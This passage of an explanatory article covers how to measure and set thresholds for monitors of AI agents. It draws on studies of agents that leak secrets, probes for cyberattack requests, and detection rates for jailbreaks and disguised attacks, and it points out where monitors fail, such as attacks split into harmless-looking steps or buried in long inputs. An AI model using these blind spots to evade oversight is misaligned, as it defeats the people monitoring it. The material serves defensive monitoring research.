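The main monitor was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to judge each step. It had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. On the 216 runs, it raised about 103 true alarms and six false ones, a precision of 94%. Felicia and colleagues calculated that its precision would fall to about 60% at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of violations in their larger test collection.

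The next table extends that calculation to a base rate of 0.1% and to three other monitors from the study. One was the same kind of judge running on OpenAI's o4-mini. Another searched each step for 847 suspicious text patterns, and the third checked steps against 23 categories of forbidden behaviour.

| Monitor | Recall | FPR | Precision at 50% failures | At 8.1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
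| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 94% | 60% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini judge | 88% | 0.9% | 99% | 90% | 9% |
| Text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 53% | 8.9% | 0.11% |
| Behaviour rules | 24.1% | 25.0% | 49% | 7.8% | 0.10% |

If 0.1% of runs were failures, about 59 of every 60 alarms from the GPT-4.1-mini judge would be false. The o4-mini judge misses more violations, but a larger share of its alarms is real at every base rate in the table. This advantage is uncertain because its false positive rate of 0.9% comes from a single false alarm in 108 harmless runs.

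A run that the pattern matcher flags is hardly more likely to contain a violation than a run chosen at random. Even its correct alarms are often lucky. The researchers had labelled the step at which each violation began, and in the runs with violations, more than three quarters of the pattern matcher's alarms came before that step, while the agent was still doing harmless work. Precision per run counts these alarms as correct because a violation occurred later in the run.

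Felicia and colleagues describe 8.1% as a realistic and deliberately conservative base rate, comparing it with higher failure rates from other sources, including tests of risky or harmful agent behaviour. But they also say they had to generate their runs partly because genuine violations in production are too rare for statistical evaluation. This suggests that the base rate in ordinary use is well below 8.1%, which would put precision well below 60%.

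The 60% figure also takes its FPR from the 216-run test but its base rate from the larger collection. The harmless runs in the test closely resemble runs with violations, while most harmless runs in the collection do not. The judge might raise false alarms less often on the collection, which would improve its precision.

The same study found the opposite on 1,278 paired runs, where the GPT-4.1-mini judge had a recall of only 62% and an FPR of 36.4%. These rates would give a precision of 13% if 8.1% of runs were failures. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to those runs sharing templates with the ones they had used to develop the detection patterns. This could explain why the pattern matcher had a much lower FPR there, but it is less clear why shared templates would make the judge's FPR so much higher.

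### A test set in which 87% of runs fail

A detector can also have high precision because the agent it monitors nearly always fails. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task unfinished without producing an error. Their agents handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers and were judged successful or not by the final state of the company's database.

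Naagarajan and Streif's detector needs no examples of failure. Before each step, it measures how far the agent's activations are from the average in successful runs. The largest distance in a run determines its score. The full version also uses the wording of the run and any errors from the agent's tools. To fix the false positive rate at 10%, they set the threshold at the score that 10% of successful runs exceed.

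At this threshold, the full detector had a recall of 63% and a precision of 98%. Precision was between 96% and 99% across all the reported versions and thresholds. But the agent, a small model called Llama-3.1-8B, had failed in 144 of the 165 runs, so flagging every run would give a precision of 87%. The detector raised 91 true alarms and two false ones, and there were only 21 successful runs on which it could have raised a false alarm.

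Naagarajan and Streif point out that no real deployment has such a failure rate, and they recalculated precision for lower ones:

| FPR | Recall | Precision at 87% failures | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

They conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review, not replace it. Even so, base rates of 5% and 1% are high compared with the rate in the million-run example. If one run in 10,000 failed, the detector's precision at an FPR of 10% would be about 0.06%.

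### What accuracy, F-scores and AUROC hide

A monitor that never raises an alarm scores higher on accuracy as failures become rarer. In the million-run example, its accuracy would be 99.99%, compared with 99.0% for the example monitor at an FPR of 1%.

Precision can fall when positives are rarer, even if accuracy stays the same. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares two sets of 20 cases, one with ten positives and one with five. The classifier has a recall of 60%, a false positive rate of 40% and an accuracy of 60% on both sets, but its precision is 60% on the set with ten positives and 33% on the set with five.

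The F1 score leaves out harmless runs that raise no alarm, so a large number of them cannot inflate it. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In terms of counts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). F1 does not show whether precision or recall is low, because a monitor with 90% precision and 10% recall has the same F1 as one with 10% precision and 90% recall.

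F1 also depends on the base rate, because precision does. Naagarajan and Streif had a language model, Mistral-Small-24B, score 660 agent runs for failure. The agents had failed in 596 of them. The model gave the maximum score of 100 to 640 runs, including all 64 successful ones, and 0 to the other 20, which were all failures. If a score of 100 counts as an alarm, the model's precision is 90%, its recall 97% and its F1 0.93. But its AUROC was 0.483, slightly worse than random scoring, and flagging all 660 runs would have given a higher F1 of 0.95.

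The F-beta score lets an operator give recall more or less weight:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The denominator of the F_β score, in counts, is (1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN, so a missed failure weighs as much as β² false alarms. Saito and Rehmsmeier list 0.5, 1 and 2 as the common values of β, and the highest of these equates a miss with only four false alarms. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms would need a β of 10, and with that value a different threshold scores best in the million-run example.

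| FPR | F1 | F2 | F10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

F1 and F2 are higher at the threshold where the monitor misses 76 of 100 failures, while F10 is higher at the one where it misses 54. F1 therefore weights missed failures against false alarms in a way that few operators would choose.

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, because it compares one failure with one harmless run at a time, however many there are of each. This lets researchers compare results from test sets with different shares of failures, but it also means that AUROC does not measure precision. The million-run monitor has an AUROC of 0.983 whether one in two runs is a failure or one in 10,000.

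### Precision–recall curves and ROC curves

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. At a known base rate, every point on it corresponds to a point on the ROC curve, so the two plots contain the same information about the monitor, but changes in precision are easier to see on the precision–recall plot. In the million-run example, the operating points with FPRs of 0.1% and 1% both lie within the leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot, while the precision–recall plot shows precision falling from 4.4% to 0.7%.

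Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for the precision–recall plot because readers of an ROC plot tend to misinterpret a low false positive rate as a sign that a classifier is reliable, even when harmless cases greatly outnumber failures. Precision is more practical because it measures the share of flagged cases that are real failures.

A monitor's precision–recall curve shifts when the base rate changes, which is a serious drawback. Random scoring, for example, gives a flat line at the height of the base rate. The area under the million-run monitor's curve is about 0.15, but it would be about 0.98 on a test set with equal numbers of failures and harmless runs. The curve therefore predicts performance in use only if the test set has a realistic share of failures, or if the researchers recalculate precision for a realistic share.

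McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute a related claim, that the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is a better measure than AUROC whenever positives are rare. They show that the two areas differ in how they weigh false alarms. Set the threshold t at the score of each failure in turn, and average over all failures:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

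AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / alarm rate(t)]

The alarm rate is the share of all runs that score above the threshold t. It is small at high thresholds, so dividing by it gives more weight to false alarms there. In the million-run example, a false alarm counts about 80 times as much at the threshold where the FPR is 0.01% as at the threshold where it is 1%.

Suppose a detector ranks six runs, from the highest score to the lowest, as harmless, failure, harmless, harmless, failure, harmless. Swapping either the first two runs or the fourth and fifth raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.63. The average of the precision at each failure, a common estimate of AUPRC, rises from 0.45 to 0.70 if the first two are swapped, but only to 0.50 if the fourth and fifth are. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, swapping a harmless run ranked just above a failure with that failure improves AUROC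 by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPRC more near the top.

They therefore argue that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses, as when a drug developer can test only a few promising molecules. For cancer screening, where a miss is worse, they recommend AUROC, because the threshold will be low and improvements at the top of the ranking won't change which patients the test misses. They also prefer AUROC for comparing models before anyone knows how bad each kind of error will be.

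The other objection to AUPRC concerns groups with different base rates. In simulations with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, selecting models by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. In one version, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker, with mixed results where the groups had similar base rates. A company that uses one monitor for several products could face the same problem if some products fail more often than others.

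McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is a better measure when positives are rare, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The source they cited most often argues that the curve can be more informative, but not that AUPRC is a better measure.

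That distinction resolves much of the disagreement with Saito and Rehmsmeier, who mainly argue for the precision-recall plot. McDermott and colleagues accept that curves help people decide how to use a model, and they encourage researchers to report several measures. The two papers do conflict over the areas under the curves, since Saito and Rehmsmeier also consider AUPRC effective for comparing classifiers.

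Monitors for rare failures do not fit neatly into either of McDermott and colleagues' main cases. A missed failure may do great harm, as in cancer screening, but the low threshold this calls for often produces more false alarms than the operator can handle. In the million-run example, even an FPR of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day, so differences in how monitors rank the other 99% of harmless runs hardly matter. AUROC includes those differences, and AUPRC gives most weight to the very top of the ranking, regardless of how the operator weighs missed failures against false alarms. A more direct comparison uses each monitor's recall at the highest FPR the operator can accept, together with the precision the formula gives for several plausible base rates.

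## How repeated checks in one run multiply false alarms

The monitor in the million-run example scores each run once, but monitors of AI agents often check a run many times. They may check every token, command or call to the model, and they raise an alarm as soon as one score crosses the threshold. Each check on a harmless run is another chance of a false alarm, so a low FPR per check can become a high FPR per run.

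### Choosing the alarm unit

The rate that matters depends on what the operator does when an alarm goes off. Raghav (2026) considers two responses in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. If each alarm sends one call to a reviewer, the FPR per call determines the reviewers' workload. If an alarm stops the agent, the disruption depends on how many harmless runs contain at least one alarm, so the FPR should be measured per run.

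Gao used an even larger unit, ten attempts by an agent at the same test case, which would suit an operator whose system retries its tasks. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. But with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in at most 5% of the ten-attempt units, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. Gao notes that collecting more data on single attempts can't correct a badly chosen unit.

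### The chance of at least one false alarm

Let p be the FPR of a single check. The check stays silent on a harmless run with probability 1 − p. If a run has n checks and their errors are independent, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

FPR per run = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| FPR per check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
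| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

If the monitor in the million-run example made 20 independent checks per run, each with an FPR of 1%, it would raise false alarms on about 182,000 harmless runs a day instead of 10,000. Anthropic's FPR of 0.4% per command would cause at least one false alarm in about a third of harmless sessions with 100 commands, again assuming independence. A probe that fires on its highest-scoring token can raise a false alarm at any of the thousands of tokens in a long document.

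An operator can also start from the FPR they will accept per run, R, and solve for the FPR per check:

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

If the FPR for a run of 100 checks must stay at 1%, each check can have an FPR of only about 0.01%. In the million-run example, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.72. If a failure shows up in only one of the 100 checks, the monitor will catch about 24% of failures, compared with 75% if it made only that check.

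### When the checks are not independent

Checks on the same run usually share a user, a task and much of their text, so their errors tend to occur together. Without assuming independence, Gao gives these bounds:

p ≤ FPR per run ≤ min(1, np)

Suppose a monitor makes 20 checks on each of 1,000 harmless runs, with an FPR of 5% per check. It raises 1,000 false alarms on average, but the FPR per run depends on how those alarms are distributed. It is lowest, at 5%, if they all fall on the same 50 runs. If the errors are independent, about 642 runs get at least one false alarm, so the FPR per run is about 64%. It is highest, at 100%, if every run gets exactly one.

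Clustered errors therefore stop fewer harmless runs. A programmer doing legitimate security work may set off the monitor again and again while most other users never see an alarm. Clustering doesn't reduce the number of alarms, though, so it doesn't help an operator who reviews each one separately.

The upper bound is higher than the figure from the formula, so independence is not the worst case. To keep the FPR per run within an accepted level under any pattern of errors, an operator can divide that level by the number of checks. For 1% over 100 checks, this gives 0.01% per check, almost the same as the calculation that assumes independence.

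The false alarm rate can depend more on the monitor than on the number of checks. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight language models monitor solutions to hard physics problems for errors. In one test, the monitors saw each solution one step at a time, and an objection to any step counted as an alarm for the whole solution. Claude Fable 5 raised false alarms on about 3% of the error-free solutions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on about 82%.

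### What repeated checks do for recall

Repeated checks also give the monitor more chances to catch a real failure. If a failure leaves traces in k steps and the monitor catches each trace with probability r, independently of the others, recall per run is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. At the threshold of 3.72, where a single check catches 24% of failures, five traces would raise recall to about 75%.

The gain is much smaller when every step of a failure looks almost harmless, as when an agent splits an attack into innocent-looking pieces. Suppose the monitor flags 6% of the steps in failing runs and 5% of the steps in harmless ones. Over 20 independent steps, recall rises to 71%, but the FPR rises to 64%. If the two per-step rates were equal, the per-run rates would also be equal, however many steps the monitor checked. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) also argues that raising an alarm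 on any flagged step increases recall mainly by allowing more false alarms, unless single steps carry more evidence.

Checking step by step can even lower recall, because the monitor judges each step without seeing what follows. The monitors Yeadon and colleagues tested missed 42% of flawed solutions on average when they judged one step at a time, and 38% when they read the finished solution. The step-by-step test also split up the text and required many more decisions, so the difference is not due only to hiding later steps.

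Recall can also look better than it is if failing runs are longer than successful ones. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, all 262 failures ran to the 220-step limit. A score based only on the number of steps since the robot last made progress separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.979. The AUROC fell to 0.637 when the comparison used only an early part of each run, so much of the score's apparent skill came from run length.

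### A study of agents that leak secrets

In an experiment published in October 2026, Raghav measured false alarms both per call and per run. One AI agent had a secret, such as a password-like token for deploying software, and was told never to share it. A second agent asked for the secret over up to 20 rounds of messages. The first agent, which ran on the open model Qwen3-32B, refused throughout in some runs and gave in during others.

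The monitor was a probe that read the agent's activations before each call produced any output. Raghav set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, where the second agent never asked for the secret. These control episodes came from the development data. The test data were new:

- 38 leaking episodes, in which the agent revealed the secret
- 51 refusing episodes, in which it received requests but never revealed the secret
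- 19 control episodes

The probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in refusing episodes. But the median refusing episode had 23 calls. If false alarms were independent and occurred at the nominal rate of 5% per call, 69% of episodes of that length would have at least one. The probe flagged 30 of the 51 refusing episodes (59%).

Raghav attributes the difference to clustering. The gap of ten percentage points could also be chance, since there were only 51 episodes. The 69% figure also assumes that every episode has the median length. The difference between scenarios is better evidence for clustering. The probe flagged 14.3% of calls in refusing episodes about an integration code, but only 1.9% in those about a reserve price.

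Raghav then raised the threshold until the probe flagged only about one refusing episode in twenty.

| Episodes with at least one alarm | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking, by the first leak | 33 of 38 (87%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Refusing | 30 of 51 (59%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |
| Control | 12 of 19 (63%) | 0 of 19 |

A probe that catches most leaks at a modest FPR per call thus catches only about a quarter of leaking episodes once the operator limits how many harmless episodes the probe may stop. Even this result may be too favourable, because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes themselves, to show the trade-off. A per-episode threshold chosen on the training episodes flagged 29% of refusing test episodes instead of about 5%. The 26% catch rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 58%.

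The same experiment shows how repeated checks can make a weaker monitor look better than it is. Jev, a commercial language model that read the conversation as text, caught only 10 of the 38 leaking calls at a threshold where it flagged slightly fewer calls in refusing episodes than the probe did. Yet it raised an alarm at or before the first leak in 28 of the 38 leaking episodes (74%). In at least 18 of those 28, it flagged an earlier call but missed the leaking one. Stopping the agent at the first alarm would still have prevented those leaks, but it would also have stopped 61% of the refusing episodes.

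### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can also combine the evidence from several steps before it decides. Suppose each step has its own independent score, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in harmless runs and 1 in failures. If the monitor adds up n scores, the difference between the two means grows to n, while the standard deviation grows only to √n. The groups are then √n standard deviations apart. With one decision after n steps and an FPR of 1%, recall is as follows:

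| Steps before the decision | Separation in standard deviations | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 37% |
| 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 16 | 4 | 95% |

Checking nine scores separately and raising an alarm on any high one would catch only about 16% of failures at the same false positive rate per run. Adding up the scores works far better here because every step provides a little evidence. But the agent has taken nine steps by the time the monitor decides, and it may already have done the damage.

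A monitor that checks the running total after every step can stop some failures sooner, but it again gets many chances to raise a false alarm. A method from sequential testing, the branch of statistics that deals with data arriving over time, avoids this problem. After each step, the monitor calculates the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far. In a harmless run, this ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and cannot go into debt. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 coins, however long the game lasts. So if the monitor raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 100, its FPR per run is at most 1% for any number of checks.

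The guarantee requires the exact likelihood ratio, which has to be estimated in practice. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, estimate it from labelled runs and then set the threshold using the highest value that each successful run reaches. They tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, with a language model estimating the chance of success after each step. At a permitted FPR of 40% per run, they compared three rules:

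| Rule | Successful runs flagged | Unsuccessful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if the estimated chance of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Original scores, with a threshold set per run | 12% | 36% |
| Accumulated evidence, with a threshold set per run | 31% | 78% |

Only the simple rule in the first row exceeded the false-alarm limit. A 40% chance of success is not the same as a 40% FPR, and checking after every step made the mismatch worse. Accumulating the evidence caught more than twice as many unsuccessful runs as the original scores did with a per-run threshold, but it also came closer to the limit.

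*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares how quickly monitors react by measuring detection delay, the share of a run's steps that a monitor has processed when it correctly raises an alarm. The delay is averaged over only the failures the monitor catches. A monitor that catches only blatant failures can therefore have a short delay, so the measure is useful only alongside recall.

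Schirmer and colleagues compared a single threshold on each step's score with two versions of the accumulating test, using step-by-step solutions to math problems. The single threshold flagged incorrect solutions after about half of their steps on average. The accumulating tests caught at least as many incorrect solutions, but much later, and one version exceeded its permitted FPR in some settings.

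Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite on problems from the same collection. At a permitted FPR of 30%, their test took 5.5 steps on average to flag an unsuccessful run, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. The two groups used different models to write and score the solutions, and they measured delay differently. Accumulating evidence does not always delay the alarm. If weak signs appear early, the total can reach the threshold before any single score is high enough.

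Some runs provide little early evidence to accumulate. In Raghav's development episodes, the probe identified the call about to leak the secret with an AUROC of 0.96. Its AUROC was only 0.75 for predicting one call earlier whether the next call would leak, and 0.53, barely better than chance, for predicting whether an episode would ever leak. An operator who wants to prevent such a leak has to act between the probe's alarm and the delivery of the agent's next message.

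## How to choose the threshold

A monitor's ROC curve shows the combinations of recall and FPR its operator can choose from. The right choice depends on facts that the curve does not contain, such as how much harm a missed failure does, how much trouble a false alarm causes, or how many alarms staff can investigate.

### Four rules for setting a threshold

Which rule fits depends on which of these facts the operator knows best.

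- An operator who can put a figure on both kinds of error can minimise expected cost. This suits routine business errors, such as a wrong reply to a customer that leads to a refund.
- An operator who can tolerate only so many false alarms can maximise recall within a false-alarm budget. This suits a monitor that blocks users automatically, because too many wrong blocks would make the product unusable.
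- An operator who has promised to catch a certain share of failures can minimise the FPR above that recall floor. This suits the first stage of a system in which later checks weed out false alarms.
- An operator with a fixed number of reviewers can give them the highest-scoring cases each day, as many as they can handle. This suits audits of finished runs, where nobody has to decide before the day is over.

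The table applies each rule to the million-run example.

| Rule | Setting | Threshold | Recall | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected cost | A miss costs 1,000 false alarms | 2.27 | 77% | 11,700 |
| False-alarm budget | FPR of at most 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 1,000 |
| Recall floor | Recall of at least 95% | 1.36 | 95% | 87,700 |
| Highest-scoring cases | 1,000 reviews a day | 3.10 | 46% | 954 |

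Choosing a threshold to meet a false-alarm budget requires only harmless runs, which are easy to collect, while meeting a recall floor requires examples of failures, which are scarce. Schirmer and colleagues describe how to calibrate a monitor to limit either the chance of flagging a safe run or the chance of missing an unsafe one. Gao uses a false-alarm budget as a proxy for the burden of unnecessary reviews and blocks, but did not measure that burden.

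Reviewing a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases needs no labelled data and keeps the workload within what staff can handle. But the number of reviews doesn't rise when something goes badly wrong. If 1,000 runs failed in one day instead of 100, reviewers in the example would find about 405 failures in their 1,000 cases, and recall would fall from 46% to about 40%. With a fixed threshold, recall would stay at 46% and the number of alarms would rise to about 1,400, so the operator would at least know that something had changed.

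### Deriving the cost rule

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a run has probability p of being a failure, the two options have these expected costs:

cost of raising an alarm = (1 − p) × C_FP

cost of staying silent = p × C_FN

An alarm is the cheaper option when p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

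*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this rule to alerts about possible attacks on a computer network. It treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so analysts should look at any alert whose probability of being a real attack is above 1/11, or 9.1%.

The same rule can use the likelihood ratio L(x) from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The odds that a run is a failure equal the base-rate odds multiplied by L(x). With π as the base rate, the operator should raise an alarm when

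L(x) > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

In the million-run example, (1 − π)/π is 9,999 and L(x) = exp(3x − 4.5). If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the likelihood ratio must exceed about 10, which puts the threshold at a score of 2.27. These are the best thresholds at other costs:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Alarm if p exceeds | Threshold | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3.04 | 49% | 0.12% |
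| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | −0.04 | 99.9% | 51% |

When a miss has a cost of 10,000, the rule flags every run that is more likely to be a failure than the average run. The threshold falls without limit as the cost of a miss rises, so an operator who gave a miss unlimited cost would have to flag every run and would not need a monitor.

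*Removable Defects* (2026) credits the rule to the computer scientist C. K. Chow and calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant." The same monitor should therefore have a lower threshold for an agent that can delete a company's database than for one that works with disposable copies. The paper concludes that a system is badly built if its operator cannot adjust the threshold when the stakes change.

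The threshold should also change with the base rate. If 10 runs a day failed instead of 100, and a miss were still as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold would rise to 3.04 and recall would fall to 49%. The failure odds and the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm affect the best threshold only through their product, so overestimating the base rate tenfold has the same effect as overestimating the harm of a miss tenfold.

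Many monitors give a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but is not the p in the rule. Suppose developers train a probe on equal numbers of failures and harmless runs, and it gives one run a score of 0.9. At best, this means the evidence is nine times as common among failures as among harmless runs. If 1 in 10,000 runs is a failure, this run's chance of being one is about 0.09%. That is just too low for an alarm if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

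The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing is also a simplification. Reviewers spend time on real failures too, and an alarm may come too late to prevent all the harm. C_FN should therefore be the harm that an alarm would prevent, minus the cost of responding to the alarm.

### A case with prices

In ordinary business, an operator can sometimes state the costs in money. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) considers a language model that drafts replies to customers, with a monitor that checks the drafts for errors. The paper assumes that 2% of drafts contain an error, each error that reaches a customer costs $50, and each false alarm costs $0.42. Without the monitor, 20 errors would reach customers in every 1,000 drafts, at a cost of $1,000.

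At these prices, the cost rule flags any draft with more than a 0.8% chance of containing an error. The average draft's chance is higher than that, so flagging every draft, at about $412 per 1,000 queries, would be cheaper than having no monitor. The best monitor in the evaluation used a feature extracted from the model's activations. It caught 99% of the errors with an FPR that rounds to zero, which reduced the cost to $8.96 per 1,000 queries.

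The exact weights given to missed errors and false alarms hardly matter when a monitor separates errors from correct drafts this well, because one threshold avoids nearly all of both. They matter much more in the million-run example, where the scores overlap and failures are two hundred times rarer.

### Can anyone know the costs?

The harm from most AI failures is hard to quantify. If a detector misses a request for help with a cyberattack, the attack may come to nothing or may shut down a hospital, and the harm of wrongly refusing a user is hard to measure in the same unit. One can therefore reasonably object that a cost ratio is a guess and that the formula only makes it look precise.

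The usual reply is that every threshold implies a cost ratio anyway. A doctor who orders a biopsy once the chance of cancer reaches 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, whether or not the doctor has ever thought about it in those terms. For a monitor, the cost rule gives the implied ratio at threshold t:

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − π) / (π × L(t))

In the million-run example, a false-alarm budget of 0.1% is the best choice only if a miss is about 85 times as bad as a false alarm. A recall floor of 95% is the best choice only if a miss is about 15,000 times as bad, and a floor of 99% only if it is about 119,000 times as bad. Someone who finds both the 0.1% budget and the 99% floor reasonable is giving the same miss two weights that differ by a factor of about 1,400.

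The reply does not fully answer the objection. Calculating the implied ratio requires the base rate and the likelihood ratio, which are also uncertain for a real monitor. The calculation also doesn't show whether the implied ratio is right. An operator who can review only 1,000 alarms a day may think a miss is far worse than 85 false alarms but lack the staff to review more. The implied ratio can then help the operator decide whether to hire another reviewer, which is worthwhile if avoiding a miss is worth more than about 85 reviews.

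A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often good enough. Suppose a miss in the million-run example is actually as bad as 1,000 false alarms. An operator who sets the threshold as if the ratio were 500 or 2,000 will increase the total loss from misses and false alarms by only 6% to 8% over the minimum. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the total rises by about half when the operator assumes 100, and roughly doubles when the operator assumes 10,000.

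But for catastrophic failures, informed people may disagree about the ratio by much more than a factor of ten. Ratios of 1,000 and one million both seem defensible for a serious attack, and they lead to FPRs of 1.2% and 51%. The cost rule then excludes few thresholds, so the number of false alarms that users and staff can tolerate will usually decide the threshold.

### How Google weighted errors for its Gemini probes

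Kramár and colleagues had to make this choice for the probes they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested them on nine sets of prompts, four harmless and five harmful:

- Ordinary short prompts: 33,132 everyday coding requests.
- Ordinary long prompts: 812 coding requests padded with whole code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens.
- Short look-alikes: legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.
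- Look-alike conversations: synthetic exchanges about security that never become malicious.
- Short attacks: harmful requests that security experts collected and labelled.
- Long attacks: harmful requests placed before, after or inside large amounts of code.
- Attack conversations: synthetic exchanges that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns.
- Known jailbreaks: attacks altered with published tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.
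- Disguised attacks: attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. A second check confirmed that the answers were still harmful.

The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on look-alikes. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and a monitor should almost never flag an ordinary prompt, though flagging a security question now and then is acceptable.

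These weights seem to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed attack, but they apply to error rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. The weights 5 and 50 match the cost rule if

(C_FN × π) / (C_FP × (1 − π)) = 5 / 50

A miss then counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 if one in 100,000 is. The low weight on look-alikes needs the same correction for frequency. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 is a security question that looks like an attack, a weight of 2 makes a false alarm on that question count about 40 times as much as one on an ordinary prompt.

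The table shows error rates for two prompted Gemini models and three probes. The first four rows are false-positive rates and the next five are miss rates.

| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | Attention probe | MultiMax probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 82% |
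| Short look-alikes | 14% | 7% | 7% | 10% | 6% |
| Look-alike conversations | 20% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 10% |
| Short attacks | 9% | 16% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Long attacks | 6% | 13% | 3% | 88% | 0% |
| Attack conversations | 14% | 21% | 26% | 36% | 21% |
| Known jailbreaks | 9% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Disguised attacks | 21% | 34% | 42% | 43% | 39% |
| Weighted error | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 38% |

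The published weighted errors match what you get by averaging the rates within each of the three groups and then applying the weights. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages are 0.5% on ordinary prompts, 16.9% on look-alikes and 11.5% for misses, so the weighted error is (50 × 0.5 + 2 × 16.9 + 5 × 11.5) / 57, or 2.0%.

No detector was best on every set. All of them missed at least a fifth of the disguised attacks, which a weighted error of 2% or 3% does not reveal. The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments performed almost as well as the Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues warn that many of their results have large error bars, so small differences between the leading detectors mean little.

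### Two probes that fail in opposite ways

The attention probe and the MultiMax probe had similar error rates on short prompts. On long inputs, the MultiMax probe missed no attacks but flagged 82% of harmless prompts, while the attention probe flagged no harmless prompts but missed 88% of attacks.

The difference comes from how each probe combines information from the tokens. The attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so 900,000 tokens of ordinary code can outweigh a harmful request. The MultiMax probe has 20 parts, and each keeps only its highest-scoring token, so a short attack stands out however long the prompt is. But a harmless prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens is also much more likely than a short one to contain a few suspicious tokens.

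Neither probe is much use on long inputs at these thresholds. The attention probe scores much better under the weights because it raises no false alarms on ordinary users. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the MultiMax probe would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 9,300 times as bad as a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues trained both probes and set their thresholds without any long prompts, so the weighted error they minimised did not include these mistakes. The selected probe was also trained and given its threshold without long prompts, but it flagged only 1.2% of harmless long prompts and missed 3% of long attacks. It averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short attack can still raise the score but a single odd token has less effect. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, with 1.2% flagged and 1.3%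 missed, but took 22 times as much compute. Either change helps far more than choosing between the two original probes.

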